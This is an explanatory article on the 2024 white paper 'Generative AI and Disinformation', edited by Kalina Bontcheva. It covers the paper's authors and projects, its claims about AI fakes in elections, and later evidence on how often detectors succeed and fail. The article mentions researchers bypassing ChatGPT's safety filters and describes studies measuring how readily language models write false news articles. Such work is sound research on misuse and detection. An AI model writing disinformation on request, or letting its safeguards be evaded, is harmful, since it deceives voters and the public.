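# "Generative AI and Disinformation": the white paper edited by Kalina Bontcheva

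## What is the white paper, and who wrote it?

*Generative AI and Disinformation: Recent Advances, Challenges, and Opportunities* (2024), by Bontcheva, Papadopoulous and colleagues, is a white paper (a short report meant to inform policy) on how people use AI to produce false and misleading content, and on software for detecting it. Thirteen authors from four EU-funded research projects wrote it, and one of them, Kalina Bontcheva of the University of Sheffield, edited it. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of fact-checkers and researchers, published the paper on its website.

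"Generative AI and Disinformation" argues that generative AI, meaning models that produce new text, images, audio or video on request, has made convincing disinformation cheap to produce, and that people had used it against European voters by 2023. Detection software helps, but no program works on everything, and most text detectors work well only in English. Public researchers lack the data, money and computing power to keep up with the companies that build the generators. It therefore recommends that the EU secure access to platform data, pay for training datasets in many languages and build a shared computing facility modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

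Those requests are addressed to EU policy makers and national research funders. The paper's section on verification tools is meant for fact-checkers and journalists, and its long bibliography is for other researchers. In *Unravelling the deepfake*, CORDIS, the EU's service for research results, suggested that the paper could guide future research and policy.

The white paper's cover reads "Published February 2024", and the text cites work from that year, including a Brookings Institution study of AI in elections and a Wired article on deepfake adverts in Moldova. *New report on Generative AI and Disinformation* (2024), a post on an information literacy blog, linked to the paper on 24 February. The Italian research institute Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK), where one of the authors works, also gave February as the month of publication in its notice *Generative AI and disinformation* (2024).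 Some references date the paper to 2023, probably because one copy of the file is in a December 2023 folder on EDMO's website, most of the examples come from that year, and the authors describe the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, as still under negotiation. Most likely the authors drafted much of the text in 2023 and finished it early the next year. They wrote before the European Parliament elections of June 2024, so their comments on those elections are forecasts.

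### The basic terms

Disinformation is false or misleading content spread to deceive. Misinformation is the same kind of content spread without that intent. A program can't tell them apart by examining a photograph, because the difference lies in what the sender meant. An AI-made picture may be a harmless joke, and a genuine photograph can do damage if its caption is false.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from a vast body of text to continue a passage plausibly. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are based on LLMs. Bontcheva and colleagues stress that truth is not a goal of this training, which treats correct and incorrect statements in the data alike. The model can also mix invented facts into an otherwise accurate answer, an error known as hallucination. This description best fits the first stage of training, because companies then train their chatbots to follow instructions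 and refuse some requests.

"Generative AI and Disinformation" names two main kinds of image generator but doesn't explain how either works. One is the generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The first turns random numbers into pictures, and the second receives a mixture of these and real photographs and estimates which are real. When the second network spots a fake, the training procedure adjusts the first to make its next pictures harder to tell from photographs, and when the second is wrong, the procedure adjusts the second instead. After many rounds, the generated pictures can pass for real. StyleGAN, a family of GANs best known for generating human faces, was the usual choice for several years.

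A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Its developers add random speckle to real images in varying amounts, up to the point where nothing recognisable remains, and train a network to estimate what they added. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, guided by the user's written description. Bontcheva and colleagues write that image generation switched to diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, in 2022. Anyone could then request almost any scene by typing a sentence. The switch also mattered for detection, because researchers often train a detector on the output of one kind of generator.

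The word "deepfake" first meant a video in which one person's face replaced another's. It now covers any image, video or recording of a person that AI has made or altered. Bontcheva and colleagues call this wider use inaccurate in most cases, though they often follow it themselves. Face swapping is still one type, and another is reenactment, which changes a real person's facial movements so that, for instance, a politician appears to say something he or she never said. Audio deepfakes can be made with text-to-speech software, which reads a script in a synthetic voice, or with voice conversion, which makes one person's speech sound like another's.

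A detector is a program that estimates whether AI made a piece of content. Most detectors are neural networks trained on large collections of real and synthetic examples. They usually output a score or a probability, which a journalist still has to interpret.

### The editor, the authors and their projects

Bontcheva works in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. According to the University of Sheffield's *Professor Kalina Bontcheva*, she is Professor of Text Analysis there, and many of her earlier publications concern GATE, an open-source toolkit for processing text. Between 2014 and 2016 she led PHEME, one of the first EU projects on detecting and tracking disinformation in social media by computer. According to the European Science-Media Hub's *Kalina Bontcheva*, she gave oral evidence to a British parliamentary inquiry into fake news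 in December 2017. She later became scientific director of WeVerify, an EU project on verification tools, and of its successor, vera.ai. The university also reports 17 research grants since 2006, worth more than £8.8 million to her team, so she has long experience of the drawbacks of short-term project funding, which the white paper discusses.

EU DisinfoLab, a research organisation that took part in vera.ai, lists Bontcheva as a visiting researcher at an institute in Bulgaria and as one of the leaders of BROD, EDMO's hub for Bulgaria and Romania. These ties probably explain why the paper uses Bulgarian examples so often, although the literature mostly deals with English-speaking countries.

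Eight of the thirteen authors came from universities and technical research institutes: Sheffield, Naples, the Centre for Research and Technology Hellas in Greece, FBK in Italy, the Kempelen Institute in Slovakia and a Fraunhofer institute for digital media in Germany. Two worked for news organisations, Agence France-Presse and the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. Two were lawyers or legal researchers at KU Leuven's Centre for IT and IP Law, and the last came from Engineering, an Italian technology company. Nobody from a social media platform or a company that builds large generative models took part.

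The four projects approached disinformation from different sides:

- **vera.ai**, which began in September 2022, built detectors and other verification tools for text, images, video and audio. CORDIS's *Fighting online disinformation with trustworthy AI solutions* describes a "fact-checker-in-the-loop" method, in which material from professionals' daily checks keeps the models up to date.
- **AI4Trust**, which Riccardo Gallotti of FBK coordinated, set out to monitor social media and news sources in eight languages in near real time. As FBK explains, the software would pick out items with a high risk of misinformation, human fact-checkers would review them, and their verdicts would go back into the system to improve it.
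- **TITAN** worked for the general public. It built a chatbot that takes people through the checking of a claim by asking them questions, after the Socratic method, and leaves them to reach a conclusion.
- **AI4Media** had the widest remit. EDMO's *"AI Against Disinformation" Cluster* describes it as a centre of excellence for AI research in the media sector. Disinformation was one of its use cases, and its reports supply much of the white paper's legal material.

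*Dissemination and Outreach Activities Report* (Spangenberg and Gentil, 2025), vera.ai's own account of its publicity work, describes the white paper as a joint effort led by vera.ai. Much of the detection research in the white paper comes from that project. The white paper is not an official EU document. The EU paid for most of the research, with contributions from British and Swiss agencies, but EDMO's *New White Paper on Generative AI and Disinformation* presents the authors only as researchers whose projects are "in dialogue with EDMO". These researchers openly criticize how little the EU spends on their field.

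### The Brussels conference of June 2023

The policy half of the paper grew out of a conference in Brussels on 29 June 2023, which the same four projects organised with the European Commission. Close to 100 people attended in person at VRT, the Flemish public broadcaster, and more than 150 online. Bontcheva's four-page summary of the conference, *Meet the Future of AI*, already contains the white paper's central argument. Companies were putting billions into language models, while public funders could "barely afford tens of millions". Platforms were closing off the data that researchers needed, and universities had far less computing power than the companies. The summary ends with "The Big Ask", a call for a "CERN-like" European facility, and the white paper ends under the same heading.

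Some sentences from the summary appear almost unchanged in the white paper, including the complaint that researchers are "pretty much behind the curve". In 2023 Bontcheva wrote that the computing gap raised the question of how the Commission and national funders could work together on a shared facility. The February 2024 white paper calls it "urgent" that they do so. The summary also discussed watermarks, hidden marks that identify AI-made images and video, and warned that they were not a complete solution, but the white paper has no section on them.

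The summary discusses strategy more openly than the white paper does. In it, Bontcheva wrote that researchers should try to lobby funders and the Commission, and that "Good leverage for that are the forthcoming EU and UK elections". Eight months later, the white paper included a section on the threat to the 2024 elections. The section had real cases from Slovakia and Bulgaria to draw on, and the lobbying proposal does not make it wrong. But the proposal is a good reason to check the section's claims about elections against evidence from people who had no grant at stake.

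### What kind of document it is

The main text runs to 28 pages. After an introduction with many recent cases, the authors describe the kinds of synthetic content and their use around elections, then review detection methods for images and video, for audio, and for text. The next two sections cover tools for professionals and citizens, and ethical and legal questions such as copyright and the quality of training data. The last two cover the remaining difficulties and the authors' requests to the EU.

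"Generative AI and Disinformation" surveys existing evidence and makes a case for action, but it contains no new experiment. Nearly all the evidence comes from published studies, news reports and fact-checks, and some of the studies it relies on most come from the authors' own projects. The authors also make two claims that go beyond published work. They report that vera.ai researchers had written prompts that bypassed ChatGPT's safety filters entirely and produced disinformation that neither readers nor detectors could tell from human writing. They also report that the best detectors did much worse on short texts such as social media posts. Both findings are plausible, but the authors give no figures and cite no study for either, so readers in 2024 had to take them on trust.

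The authors build detectors professionally and ask for more funding to do it, so they have an interest in how serious the threat is thought to be and how much Europe spends to meet it. They are candid about how often detectors fail, which counts in their favour, although those failures also support their case for more funding. They describe the technical limits of their own tools from direct experience.

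### What became of vera.ai

vera.ai, the white paper's leading project, was due to finish in mid-September 2025 but received a six-week extension. It ended on 31 October, according to *And that's a wrap!* (2025) by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), a project partner. Most of the project's work is still available. Deutsche Welle's *Completing vera.ai* counts 23 tools and services that the project created or improved, most of them free to use. The best known is a browser extension for checking online content, which more than 160,000 people a week were using in early 2026. The white paper reported more than 100,000 users two years earlier, but did not say over what period.

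Deutsche Welle called the close of vera.ai "the end of an era" because the project was the third in a line of EU-funded projects that began in 2016. The broadcaster expected several new projects on disinformation to start later in 2026. Bontcheva and colleagues had complained in the white paper about this pattern of fixed-term projects that run largely on their own.

Bontcheva later helped lead the drafting of an EU code on labelling AI-generated content. In *Experts named to lead EU generative AI code of practice*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported on 5 November, days after vera.ai closed, that independent experts would lead the work. The European Commission's *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) names Bontcheva as chair of the first of two working groups, the one covering companies that provide generative AI. The Commission released the final version, which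 is voluntary, on 10 June 2026 (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026).

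## How does it say generative AI changes disinformation, and has that held up?

Bontcheva and colleagues argue that generative AI helps in several ways those who spread disinformation, and they give recent cases of each. The cases are real, but most prove only that somebody made a fake, and Bontcheva and colleagues often go on to conclude that the fake did damage. There is much better evidence about how much AI disinformation people produce than about how many others see it or whether it changes anyone's mind.

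### What AI makes easier

In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake social media accounts, had a budget of $1.25 million a month. By 2023, Bontcheva and colleagues write, online tutorials taught anyone to make AI images or videos for free or for tens or hundreds of dollars a month. The comparison is uneven, because the agency also had to pay people to run accounts and find an audience, while a subscription to an image generator covers only content. In one of the white paper's own cases, Facebook adverts with deepfake videos of Moldova's president reportedly earned Meta $200,000, so somebody probably paid far more to show the videos than to make them. But content has become cheap. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2023), in *Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models*, estimated that ChatGPT could have written all 1,200 fake news articles in their experiment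 for about $10.

Generative AI also produces pictures that have no original for a fact-checker to find. Much false content consists of a real picture with a wrong caption. A journalist can run a reverse image search on such a picture, or on still frames from a video, to find where it first appeared. A picture generated by Midjourney, such as the white paper's example of a father carrying children in Gaza, has no earlier source. The white paper calls this "a complete disruption" of verification work, which is too strong. Fact-checkers can still examine the details of a scene and ask who posted it first, and older kinds of fakery remain common. EDMO's *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026) connects AI with only two of the five false stories that circulated most widely in Europe in September 2026.

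Audio fakes are a particular worry just before a vote. In September 2023, days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a fake recording of a phone call appeared that seemed to compromise the party leader Michal Šimečka and cast doubt on the election. Another fake had him talking about raising beer prices. According to Bontcheva and colleagues, whoever released the call timed it for the period when Slovak media may not discuss the election and so could not effectively debunk it. The same timing would work just as well with a forged letter. The news agency AFP published a fact-check on 28 September, two days before the vote, though probably too late to reach everyone who had heard the recording. Šimečka's party came second, but "Generative AI and Disinformation" offers no evidence that the fake lost the party votes.

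People can also exploit the existence of deepfakes to deny authentic evidence, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. The white paper's main example is an official photograph of the Bulgarian prime minister speaking at the European Parliament, which a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel and some Facebook pages called a fake. The example is weak because the posts called the photo "doctored", according to the headline of the cited AFP fact-check, and people made that accusation about photographs long before generative AI. The white paper's other case is better: in a lawsuit against Tesla, the company's lawyers argued that recorded statements by Elon Musk could be deepfakes. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, distinguishes ordinary deception from the harm of a false deepfake allegation, which makes people reject something true. Public warnings about deepfakes may therefore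 do harm, because they make such denials more plausible.

### Will language models write disinformation on request?

The white paper's main evidence on text is an experiment by Vykopal and colleagues, one of whom, Ivan Srba, also contributed to the white paper. They chose 20 false narratives that professional fact-checkers had covered, four each on COVID-19, the war in Ukraine, health, US elections and regional subjects. Ten LLMs each wrote 120 English news articles, six per narrative, with three from a title alone and three from a title and a short summary.

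Two members of the team read each of the 840 articles by seven of the models. They used a five-point scale to score how coherent each article was, how much it resembled a news article, whether it supported or rejected the narrative, and whether it added plausible arguments of its own. GPT-4 also scored these articles, and was the only one to score the 360 articles by three newer models.

Falcon, a model from Abu Dhabi, refused 35 of its 120 requests and added a disclaimer to 11 more articles. ChatGPT did one or the other in 15 cases, only three of them refusals, and Vicuna did neither. Disclaimers are weak protection because anyone can delete them before publishing. The models were also more willing to support regional narratives than the most notorious health hoaxes, possibly because their training data contained less material refuting the regional ones. If that explanation is right, small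 countries have more to worry about than large ones.

Bontcheva and colleagues report that only Falcon and, in part, ChatGPT tended to disagree with the false narratives, while all the other models went along with them. This roughly fits the human ratings of seven models, but it is wrong about Llama-2. GPT-4 counted 66 refusals or disclaimers among Llama-2's 120 articles and 69 among Falcon's. Both counts are probably too high, since human raters found only 46 for Falcon, but by the same measure the two models were close. The white paper also leaves out Vykopal and colleagues' conclusion that the newer models seemed to have safer behaviour built in.

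The study showed that most of the models would write a plausible false article when asked, but it did not measure whether the articles convinced anyone or how far they would have spread. The white paper nevertheless cites it, together with vera.ai's unpublished finding that users could defeat ChatGPT's safeguards, as proof that LLMs can write "persuasive" disinformation.

Newer models are not all safer. In *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities*, Macko (2026) tested 16 models that anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. He asked them for social media texts in ten languages, half supporting a false narrative and half opposing it. Safety messages appeared in about a third of the texts from the large version of Meta's Llama 3.1, but in only about 1% of those from its successor, Llama 3.3. Alibaba's Qwen3 models almost never refused.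 Google's largest Gemma 3 model also seldom refused, though it put disclaimers in 44% of its texts. These rates understate how often the models resisted harmful requests, because they include the harmless requests. They also varied by language, from 19% in English to 5% in Hungarian.

### The forecast for 2024

Bontcheva and colleagues predicted that the 2024 elections would be "remembered as influenced by AI-generated disinformation". AI fakes appeared that year, but the available counts suggest they were a small part of the problem.

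EDMO's fact-checkers track the share of their articles that deal with AI-generated or AI-altered content. That share reached 12% in October 2025, which EDMO (2025) described as a new record, so it must have been lower in every month of 2024, including June, when the EU voted.

Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world, collected by the magazine Wired. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), they found no intention to deceive in half of them. They estimated that people could have made the deceptive ones without AI for a few hundred dollars at most, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. They concluded that political misinformation is not an AI problem. But their sample underrepresents AI-written text, because journalists notice a strange video more easily than a fluent paragraph.

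Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Speculation*, searched a sample of X posts about the US election for AI-written text. Their detectors attributed 0.9% of the posts to an LLM, though not all of those posts were false. The detected share rose as the vote approached, from 0.44% at the start of the sample to 2.39% in November.

The forecast was too strong. A Brookings study summarized in the white paper better describes what happened. It found that AI-generated content was appearing alongside out-of-context pictures and other traditional disinformation. Noémie Krack and Lidia Dutkiewicz, who co-wrote the white paper, later took a more measured tone. The stated aim of *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Disinformation* (Krack, Dutkiewicz and De Meyere, 2025) is to "debunk myths" about the technology and clarify what it can and cannot do.

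### Are the fears overblown?

The result was close to what Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier had expected. In *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), published four months before the white paper, they argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. The internet already holds far more false content than anyone can read. Most people see little of it, and the minority who want it can easily find it, so extra supply should make little difference. Higher quality should not matter much either, because crude fakes already satisfy people inclined to believe them. They also doubted that AI could make personalised propaganda much more effective, because there is little evidence that targeted political messages work.

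Bontcheva and colleagues wrote that the threat "cannot be dismissed as fear mongering", but they did not answer the argument about demand. One possible answer, described by Macko and colleagues, is that an average can hide serious risks in particular languages, platforms or communities. In their collection of social media posts that fact-checkers had examined, detectors attributed 4.7% of the Polish texts and 4.2% of the French ones to LLMs, well above the overall rate. The demand argument also depends on supply having already been plentiful. It was in English, but a foreign propagandist who could not write decent Bulgarian in 2021 can now produce it in any quantity.

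Denis Teyssou and Symeon Papadopoulos, who also co-wrote the white paper, returned to the dispute in a chapter of *Countering Disinformation in the Era of Generative AI* (2026), a book Bontcheva helped edit. In *False Alarm or Real Threat?*, Papadopoulou, Teyssou and colleagues (2026) examine AI content in public debate, election campaigns and conflicts. They stress an "urgent need for effective strategies" and also acknowledge that the technology can do good. They still see the problem as urgent, but now treat the sceptics' objection as a serious question.

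The sceptics' case was strongest in 2024. Since then, AI has become much more common in the false content that fact-checkers deal with.

### How much there is now

The counts below come from four monthly reports by EDMO's network: EDMO (2025) for October, EDMO (2026) for December, EDMO's *Monthly Report no. 1* (2026) for June, and EDMO's report on September.

| Month | Fact-checks published | Involving AI content | Share |
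|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1,722 | 210 | 12% |
| December 2025 | 1,605 | 252 | 16% |
| June 2026 | 1,361 | 210 | 15% |
| September 2026 | 1,525 | 235 | 15% |

December's figure was another record. The share has moved up and down since, falling in May and August 2026. EDMO thought a craze for AI-made clips of football fans during the World Cup probably caused June's rise. These are percentages of fact-checks, not of all disinformation. Fact-checkers choose what to investigate, and several organisations may write about the same fake. Still, roughly one fact-check in seven is a large share for a technique that few people could use in 2021.

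Video has changed most since the white paper, which says that tools for making a whole video from a written description were not yet mainstream and that nobody had recorded their use in disinformation. In September 2026, AI images and videos claiming to show the Ukrainian army forcibly recruiting men went viral in many European countries, according to EDMO. Other fake videos showed floods in Nepal and Tibet and a volcanic eruption in Indonesia. Text-to-video tools are the obvious way to make scenes like these, which don't need a real person's face or voice.

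EDMO thinks people probably shared the disaster videos to make money. The white paper concentrates on political campaigns and foreign influence, with less about people who post fakes because platforms pay for views. Political uses have grown too. Ahead of Spain's general election on 29 November 2026, AI-generated videos targeted candidates on all sides, according to EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) of 2 December. But the main theme of the disinformation was electoral fraud, which made up a quarter of the claims that Spanish fact-checkers debunked, and people can spread rumours about a rigged count without deepfakes.

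For text, the best measurements come from Macko and colleagues. In their collection of fact-checked social media posts, the share they attributed to LLMs rose from 0.93% in 2021 to 1.85% in 2023 and 2.15% in the first months of 2024. The increase is more informative than the level, because their detectors wrongly flagged about 1% of human-written posts in one benchmark, which could account for roughly all of the 2021 figure. The detectors also missed about half of the machine-written posts in that benchmark, so the real increase may be larger. Some people may have used an LLM only to translate or polish their posts. The data also end in early 2024, so they are weak evidence about the effects of 2026 models.

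Some operators have begun to automate more than the writing. The white paper mentions a network of at least 64 accounts on X that posted text from ChatGPT in 2023. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* of 30 September 2026 covered autonomous AI influence operations with links to states. AI agents, which carry out a series of actions by themselves, could do the posting and replying that once required paid staff. If they do it well, the white paper's comparison with the Internet Research Agency will be fairer than it was in 2024.

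### Who sees it, and whether it changes minds

Reach is harder to measure, partly because platforms restrict researchers' access to their data. *What's the harm?* (O'Leary, 2026) describes a study by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact and the University of Westminster of 112 false items made or altered with AI. The items had tens of millions of views in total, so at least some AI fakes reach a large audience. But fact-checkers tend to pick items that are already spreading, so the average fake probably reaches far fewer people. Views also include people who scroll past a video, whether or not they believe it.

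The strongest evidence on persuasion concerns text. A 2026 report by the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body, drew on 24 randomised trials with more than 33,000 participants, according to EU DisinfoLab's *AI Disinfo Hub*. People often rated false AI-written text as more credible than true information, even though they were getting better at spotting fake images. Conversational chatbots appeared to be even more persuasive than the fixed passages used in most of the trials. If text is the more persuasive medium, the white paper's many cases of fake pictures and recordings may draw attention away from it.

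In another experiment that EU DisinfoLab describes, researchers took real exchanges from *Question Time*, a British television debate, and had GPT-4 answer as each panellist. Nearly 1,000 people rated the imitations as more authentic, relevant and coherent than the real answers. About half the imitations did not match what the panellist had said.

A high credibility rating in a survey doesn't show a lasting change of belief, let alone a changed vote. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security research, concludes that AI-generated disinformation is at least as good as human writing at changing beliefs. Yet one of the findings behind that conclusion is that people more often judged GPT-3's text to be accurate, which doesn't show that their beliefs changed. Chatbots can also persuade people towards more accurate judgements. In a month-long study at the MIT Media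 Lab, which EU DisinfoLab also summarises, people judged claims 21% more accurately when they could debate them with a chatbot. By the fourth week, their unaided performance had fallen 15.3% below where it started.

The white paper says its examples demonstrate that generative AI has disrupted citizens' ability to tell what is real, but a list of examples can't demonstrate that. The later trials make the claim more plausible for text but don't establish that AI disinformation has changed an election result.

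### Chatbots that repeat falsehoods

A chatbot can also mislead people when nobody intends to deceive them. Bontcheva and colleagues attribute this to models being trained to produce plausible text rather than true text. They cite a 2023 study by the research organisation AlgorithmWatch, in which Microsoft's Bing Chat gave partly wrong or misleading answers to important questions about elections. They also feared that the problem would get worse, because news publishers were starting to block AI companies from collecting their articles. If reliable journalism disappeared from the training data, disinformation would make up more of what was left.

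Training is only part of the explanation, because many chatbots now search the web before they answer. In July 2026 the Berlin research centre Agora Digitale Transformation published a study of 675 news queries to five AI systems in Germany. EU DisinfoLab reports that ChatGPT and Perplexity relied mainly on journalism, while Claude, Gemini and Google's search summaries drew more on government and civil society sources. Claude cited websites from the Kremlin-linked Pravda network several times. A chatbot that accurately summarises such a page will still pass on propaganda, and removing falsehoods from its training data would not prevent this.

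The potential audience has grown quickly. The white paper cites a July 2023 survey which found that 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center found that about 49% used AI chatbots, according to EU DisinfoLab. Only 29% of those users said they trusted the information they got. That fits poorly with the white paper's warning that citizens place "disproportionate" trust in AI, although people may well act on answers they say they distrust.

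## Why does it say detectors cannot be relied on alone?

Bontcheva and colleagues argue that detectors make too many mistakes on content unlike their training data, and that even a correct result doesn't show whether a claim is true. Later tests support the warning about mistakes. Evidence available in 2023 already showed that text detectors were less reliable than the white paper suggests.

A detector gives each item a score, and the user treats anything above a chosen threshold as AI-made. Lowering the threshold catches more AI-made items but also wrongly flags more of the authentic ones. Judging a detector therefore requires both its recall (the share of AI-made items it catches) and its false positive rate (the share of authentic items it wrongly flags).

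### Images and video

AI image generators leave faint, regular patterns in their output that people can't see. Filtering out the visible scene and looking for repeating patterns in the leftover noise can reveal them. Researchers in vera.ai used this method to chart the traces of ten recent generators. Most detectors instead rely on whatever features separated real from synthetic images in their training data.

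A detector trained this way often fails to generalise to a new generator, because the new generator leaves different traces. Bontcheva and colleagues gave the example of Adobe Firefly, whose pictures most detectors missed. They concluded that a universal detector was not yet possible, and that verification tools had to run a set of specialised ones, each trained on a particular kind of generator. But every added detector is another chance of a false alarm. If five detectors each flagged 5% of real photographs, and their errors were unrelated, about 23% of real photographs would set off at least one.

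Compression makes detection even harder. Social media sites shrink pictures to save space, which removes fine detail, including some of the traces that detectors look for. Bontcheva and colleagues wrote that new file formats such as WebP made detectors obsolete. Teyssou, Porcellini and colleagues (2025) tested this format in *Evaluation report*, an account of two years of user tests of vera.ai's tools. When they converted AI images that they had already detected into WebP, the scores fell, often below their threshold of 0.70. At a workshop in Amsterdam in January 2024, they compared hundreds of copies of the same images, many of them about the war in Gaza. Detection got worse as people resized and degraded the pictures, so the team now advises fact-checkers to look for the earliest copy.

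The largest test in the report came from outside the project. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, ran vera.ai's detectors on 2,691 images in July and August 2025, about half of them fake. The images came from Deepfake-Eval-2024, a public dataset from TrueMedia.org, and from AMMeBa, a Google collection of misinformation found online. These were the results for four of the detectors at the 0.70 threshold:

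| Detector | Fake images caught | Real images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LDM | 20% | 2% |
| ITW RINE | 53% | 3% |
| ITW SPAI | 55% | 6% |
| DINO-multiGen | 65% | 5% |

The best of the four detectors missed about a third of the fakes. LDM, the main detector open to ordinary users at the time, missed four out of five. The project had chosen it because it rarely flagged real photographs, and Teyssou and colleagues treated false alarms as their main ethical concern. These figures are from mid-2025, and detectors generalise poorly, so they may miss a larger share of fakes from 2026 generators.

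A detector's false alarm can do political damage. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to enlarge the crowd in a photograph of a rally in Detroit. The photograph was real, but an American academic project set up to detect election deepfakes flagged it as AI-generated and took 24 hours to retract the result. One of vera.ai's experimental detectors made the same mistake, though vera.ai had not released it to fact-checkers. Such false alarms support the liar's dividend, because they seem to confirm claims that authentic evidence is fake.

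Video detectors cover only some kinds of deepfake. The one in vera.ai's browser plugin is designed to detect face swapping and reenactment. At a fact-checking conference in Seoul in June 2023, a speaker showed that it missed a well-known deepfake of the actor Morgan Freeman. That video relied on lip-syncing, which was absent from the detector's training data. Retraining improved its results on swapped faces, but in later tests it flagged blurred faces in the background of authentic footage from a Kremlin ceremony and a Trump rally. Teyssou and colleagues report no overall error rate for the detector.

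A detector built by vera.ai researchers avoids part of the generalisation problem by comparing a suspect video with about ten minutes of genuine footage of the same person, rather than looking for traces of a generator. It checks whether the face and voice behave as that person's normally do, and needs no retraining for each new person. This suits politicians, who are often on camera, better than private citizens.

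### Audio

Research on fake speech started late because funders took little interest until synthetic voices were good enough to be a public risk. Bontcheva and colleagues counted only three widely used open datasets for training and testing detectors. They wanted many more recordings of real speech, collected in line with EU privacy law. Without these, they warned, European researchers might spend their time copying commercial voice generators to produce training data. They also noted that publishing every detail of a detector can help people evade it, which limits how openly researchers can share their work.

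vera.ai's own audio detector shows how far results on a standard dataset can be from results on real cases. It came from the Fraunhofer institute, whose researchers Patrick Aichroth and Luca Cuccovillo contributed to the white paper. AFP first tried it on ten recordings that fact-checkers had already shown to be fake. It detected four, detected parts of two more and missed the other four. In a test of the second version, it missed 13 of 17 fakes and wrongly flagged four of ten real voices. In these small samples, then, a real recording was more likely to set it off than a fake one.

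Teyssou and colleagues concluded that the tool was not ready for release. It was far less accurate than it had been on ASVspoof, one of the three datasets named in the white paper. The developers traced some of the errors to the training material and have since fixed them. They think the wider problem is that public datasets don't represent how people make and spread fake recordings, which would mean that more data will help only if it resembles what circulates online.

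### Text

Text detectors fall into three main types. Stylistic detectors measure features of the writing, such as word choice and sentence structure. Statistical detectors use a language model to calculate how predictable each word is, since machine-written text tends to be more predictable than human writing. Fine-tuned detectors are language models that researchers have trained further on labelled examples of human and machine text.

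The white paper's main evidence on text comes from a benchmark that one of its contributors, Ivan Srba, helped to create. For *MULTITuDE*, Macko, Moro and colleagues (2023) collected human-written news articles in 11 languages and had eight LLMs write articles with the same headlines, for a total of 74,081 texts. They measured detectors by F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of a detector's flags that are correct. F1 is twice the product of the two divided by their sum, so it is high only when both are high, and a perfect detector scores 1. The team calculated F1 separately for machine and human texts and averaged the two scores.

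Detectors trained on English scored 0.93 on English but averaged only 0.69 on the other languages. German was the easiest of these, at 0.81, and Arabic the hardest, at 0.54. Tripling the amount of English training data raised the Arabic score only to 0.56. Training on English, Spanish and Russian together raised it to 0.85, although the training set still contained no Arabic. Detectors trained on Spanish also did better on German and Dutch than those trained on English, even though English is more closely related to both.

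These results support the white paper's criticism that most detectors are built around English. They also suggest that a detector doesn't need training data in every language, since detectors trained only on Russian scored 0.94 on Ukrainian. The same might be true for Bulgarian, which is also a Slavic language written in Cyrillic, but the benchmark included neither Bulgarian nor Slovak.

Three of the basic statistical detectors labelled every text as machine-made, and the others wrongly flagged more than 97% of the human texts. A program that flags everything still scores 89% for accuracy on this benchmark, because 89% of the test texts were machine-made. Its F1 score is only 0.47, the average of 0.94 for machine texts and zero for human ones. The default settings used to turn the detectors' measurements into verdicts may partly explain the poor results, but when Macko and colleagues tuned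 the settings for one method, it still flagged 98% of human texts.

The white paper nevertheless praises statistical detectors as robust, meaning that small changes to a text don't easily alter their results. Robustness is of little use in a detector that gives nearly every text the same label. The white paper adds that these detectors do worse than fine-tuned ones "in some cases", but in MULTITuDE even the weakest fine-tuned model listed scored higher than every statistical detector.

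GPTZero, a commercial detector, had the opposite fault. It flagged only 2% of human texts but missed 94% of machine-written ones. The test put GPTZero at a disadvantage, since Macko and colleagues did not class it as a multilingual tool and used a standard threshold of 0.5. GPTZero did much better in the experiment by Vykopal and colleagues, which used only English articles and where its best threshold was 0.14. They warned that people often use such detectors without adjusting the threshold to their own material.

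Text detectors also have trouble with unfamiliar generators. Vykopal and colleagues tested several versions of the same detector, each trained on the output of a different LLM. The version trained on ChatGPT's articles was the best detector in the study. The version trained on articles from OPT-IML-Max, an older model from Meta, did worse than guessing. Given a human article and a machine article, it rated the human one as more likely to be machine-written about three times out of four.

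### How often is a flag right?

Bontcheva and colleagues concluded that detectors "seem to be able" to identify long machine-written texts, such as news articles, "with high precision". Whether a detector's precision is high depends on what share of the texts it checks are machine-written.

The best detector in MULTITuDE, a fine-tuned multilingual model called mDeBERTa, caught 96.5% of the machine-generated texts, but at its default threshold it also flagged 26% of the human-written ones. Its precision was still high, with about 97% of its flags correct, because machine-generated texts made up most of the test set.

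Suppose an editor runs the detector on 10,000 articles, of which 500 are machine-made. It flags about 482 of those, but it also flags about 26% of the 9,500 human articles, or about 2,483. Only about 16% of its flags are right, so an editor who trusted them would wrongly accuse about five writers for every machine text found. With the error rates from MULTITuDE, GPTZero would flag about 31 machine texts and 215 human ones, so its flags would be no more reliable.

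A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more machine-written texts. For example, the social media detectors in *Beyond Speculation* wrongly flagged about 1% of human posts but missed about half of the machine-written ones. Among 10,000 posts, 500 of them machine-written, they would flag about 250 correctly and about 95 wrongly. Roughly 72% of the flags would be right, but the detectors would miss the other 250 machine-written posts. These results also support the white paper's unpublished finding that short posts are hard to detect.

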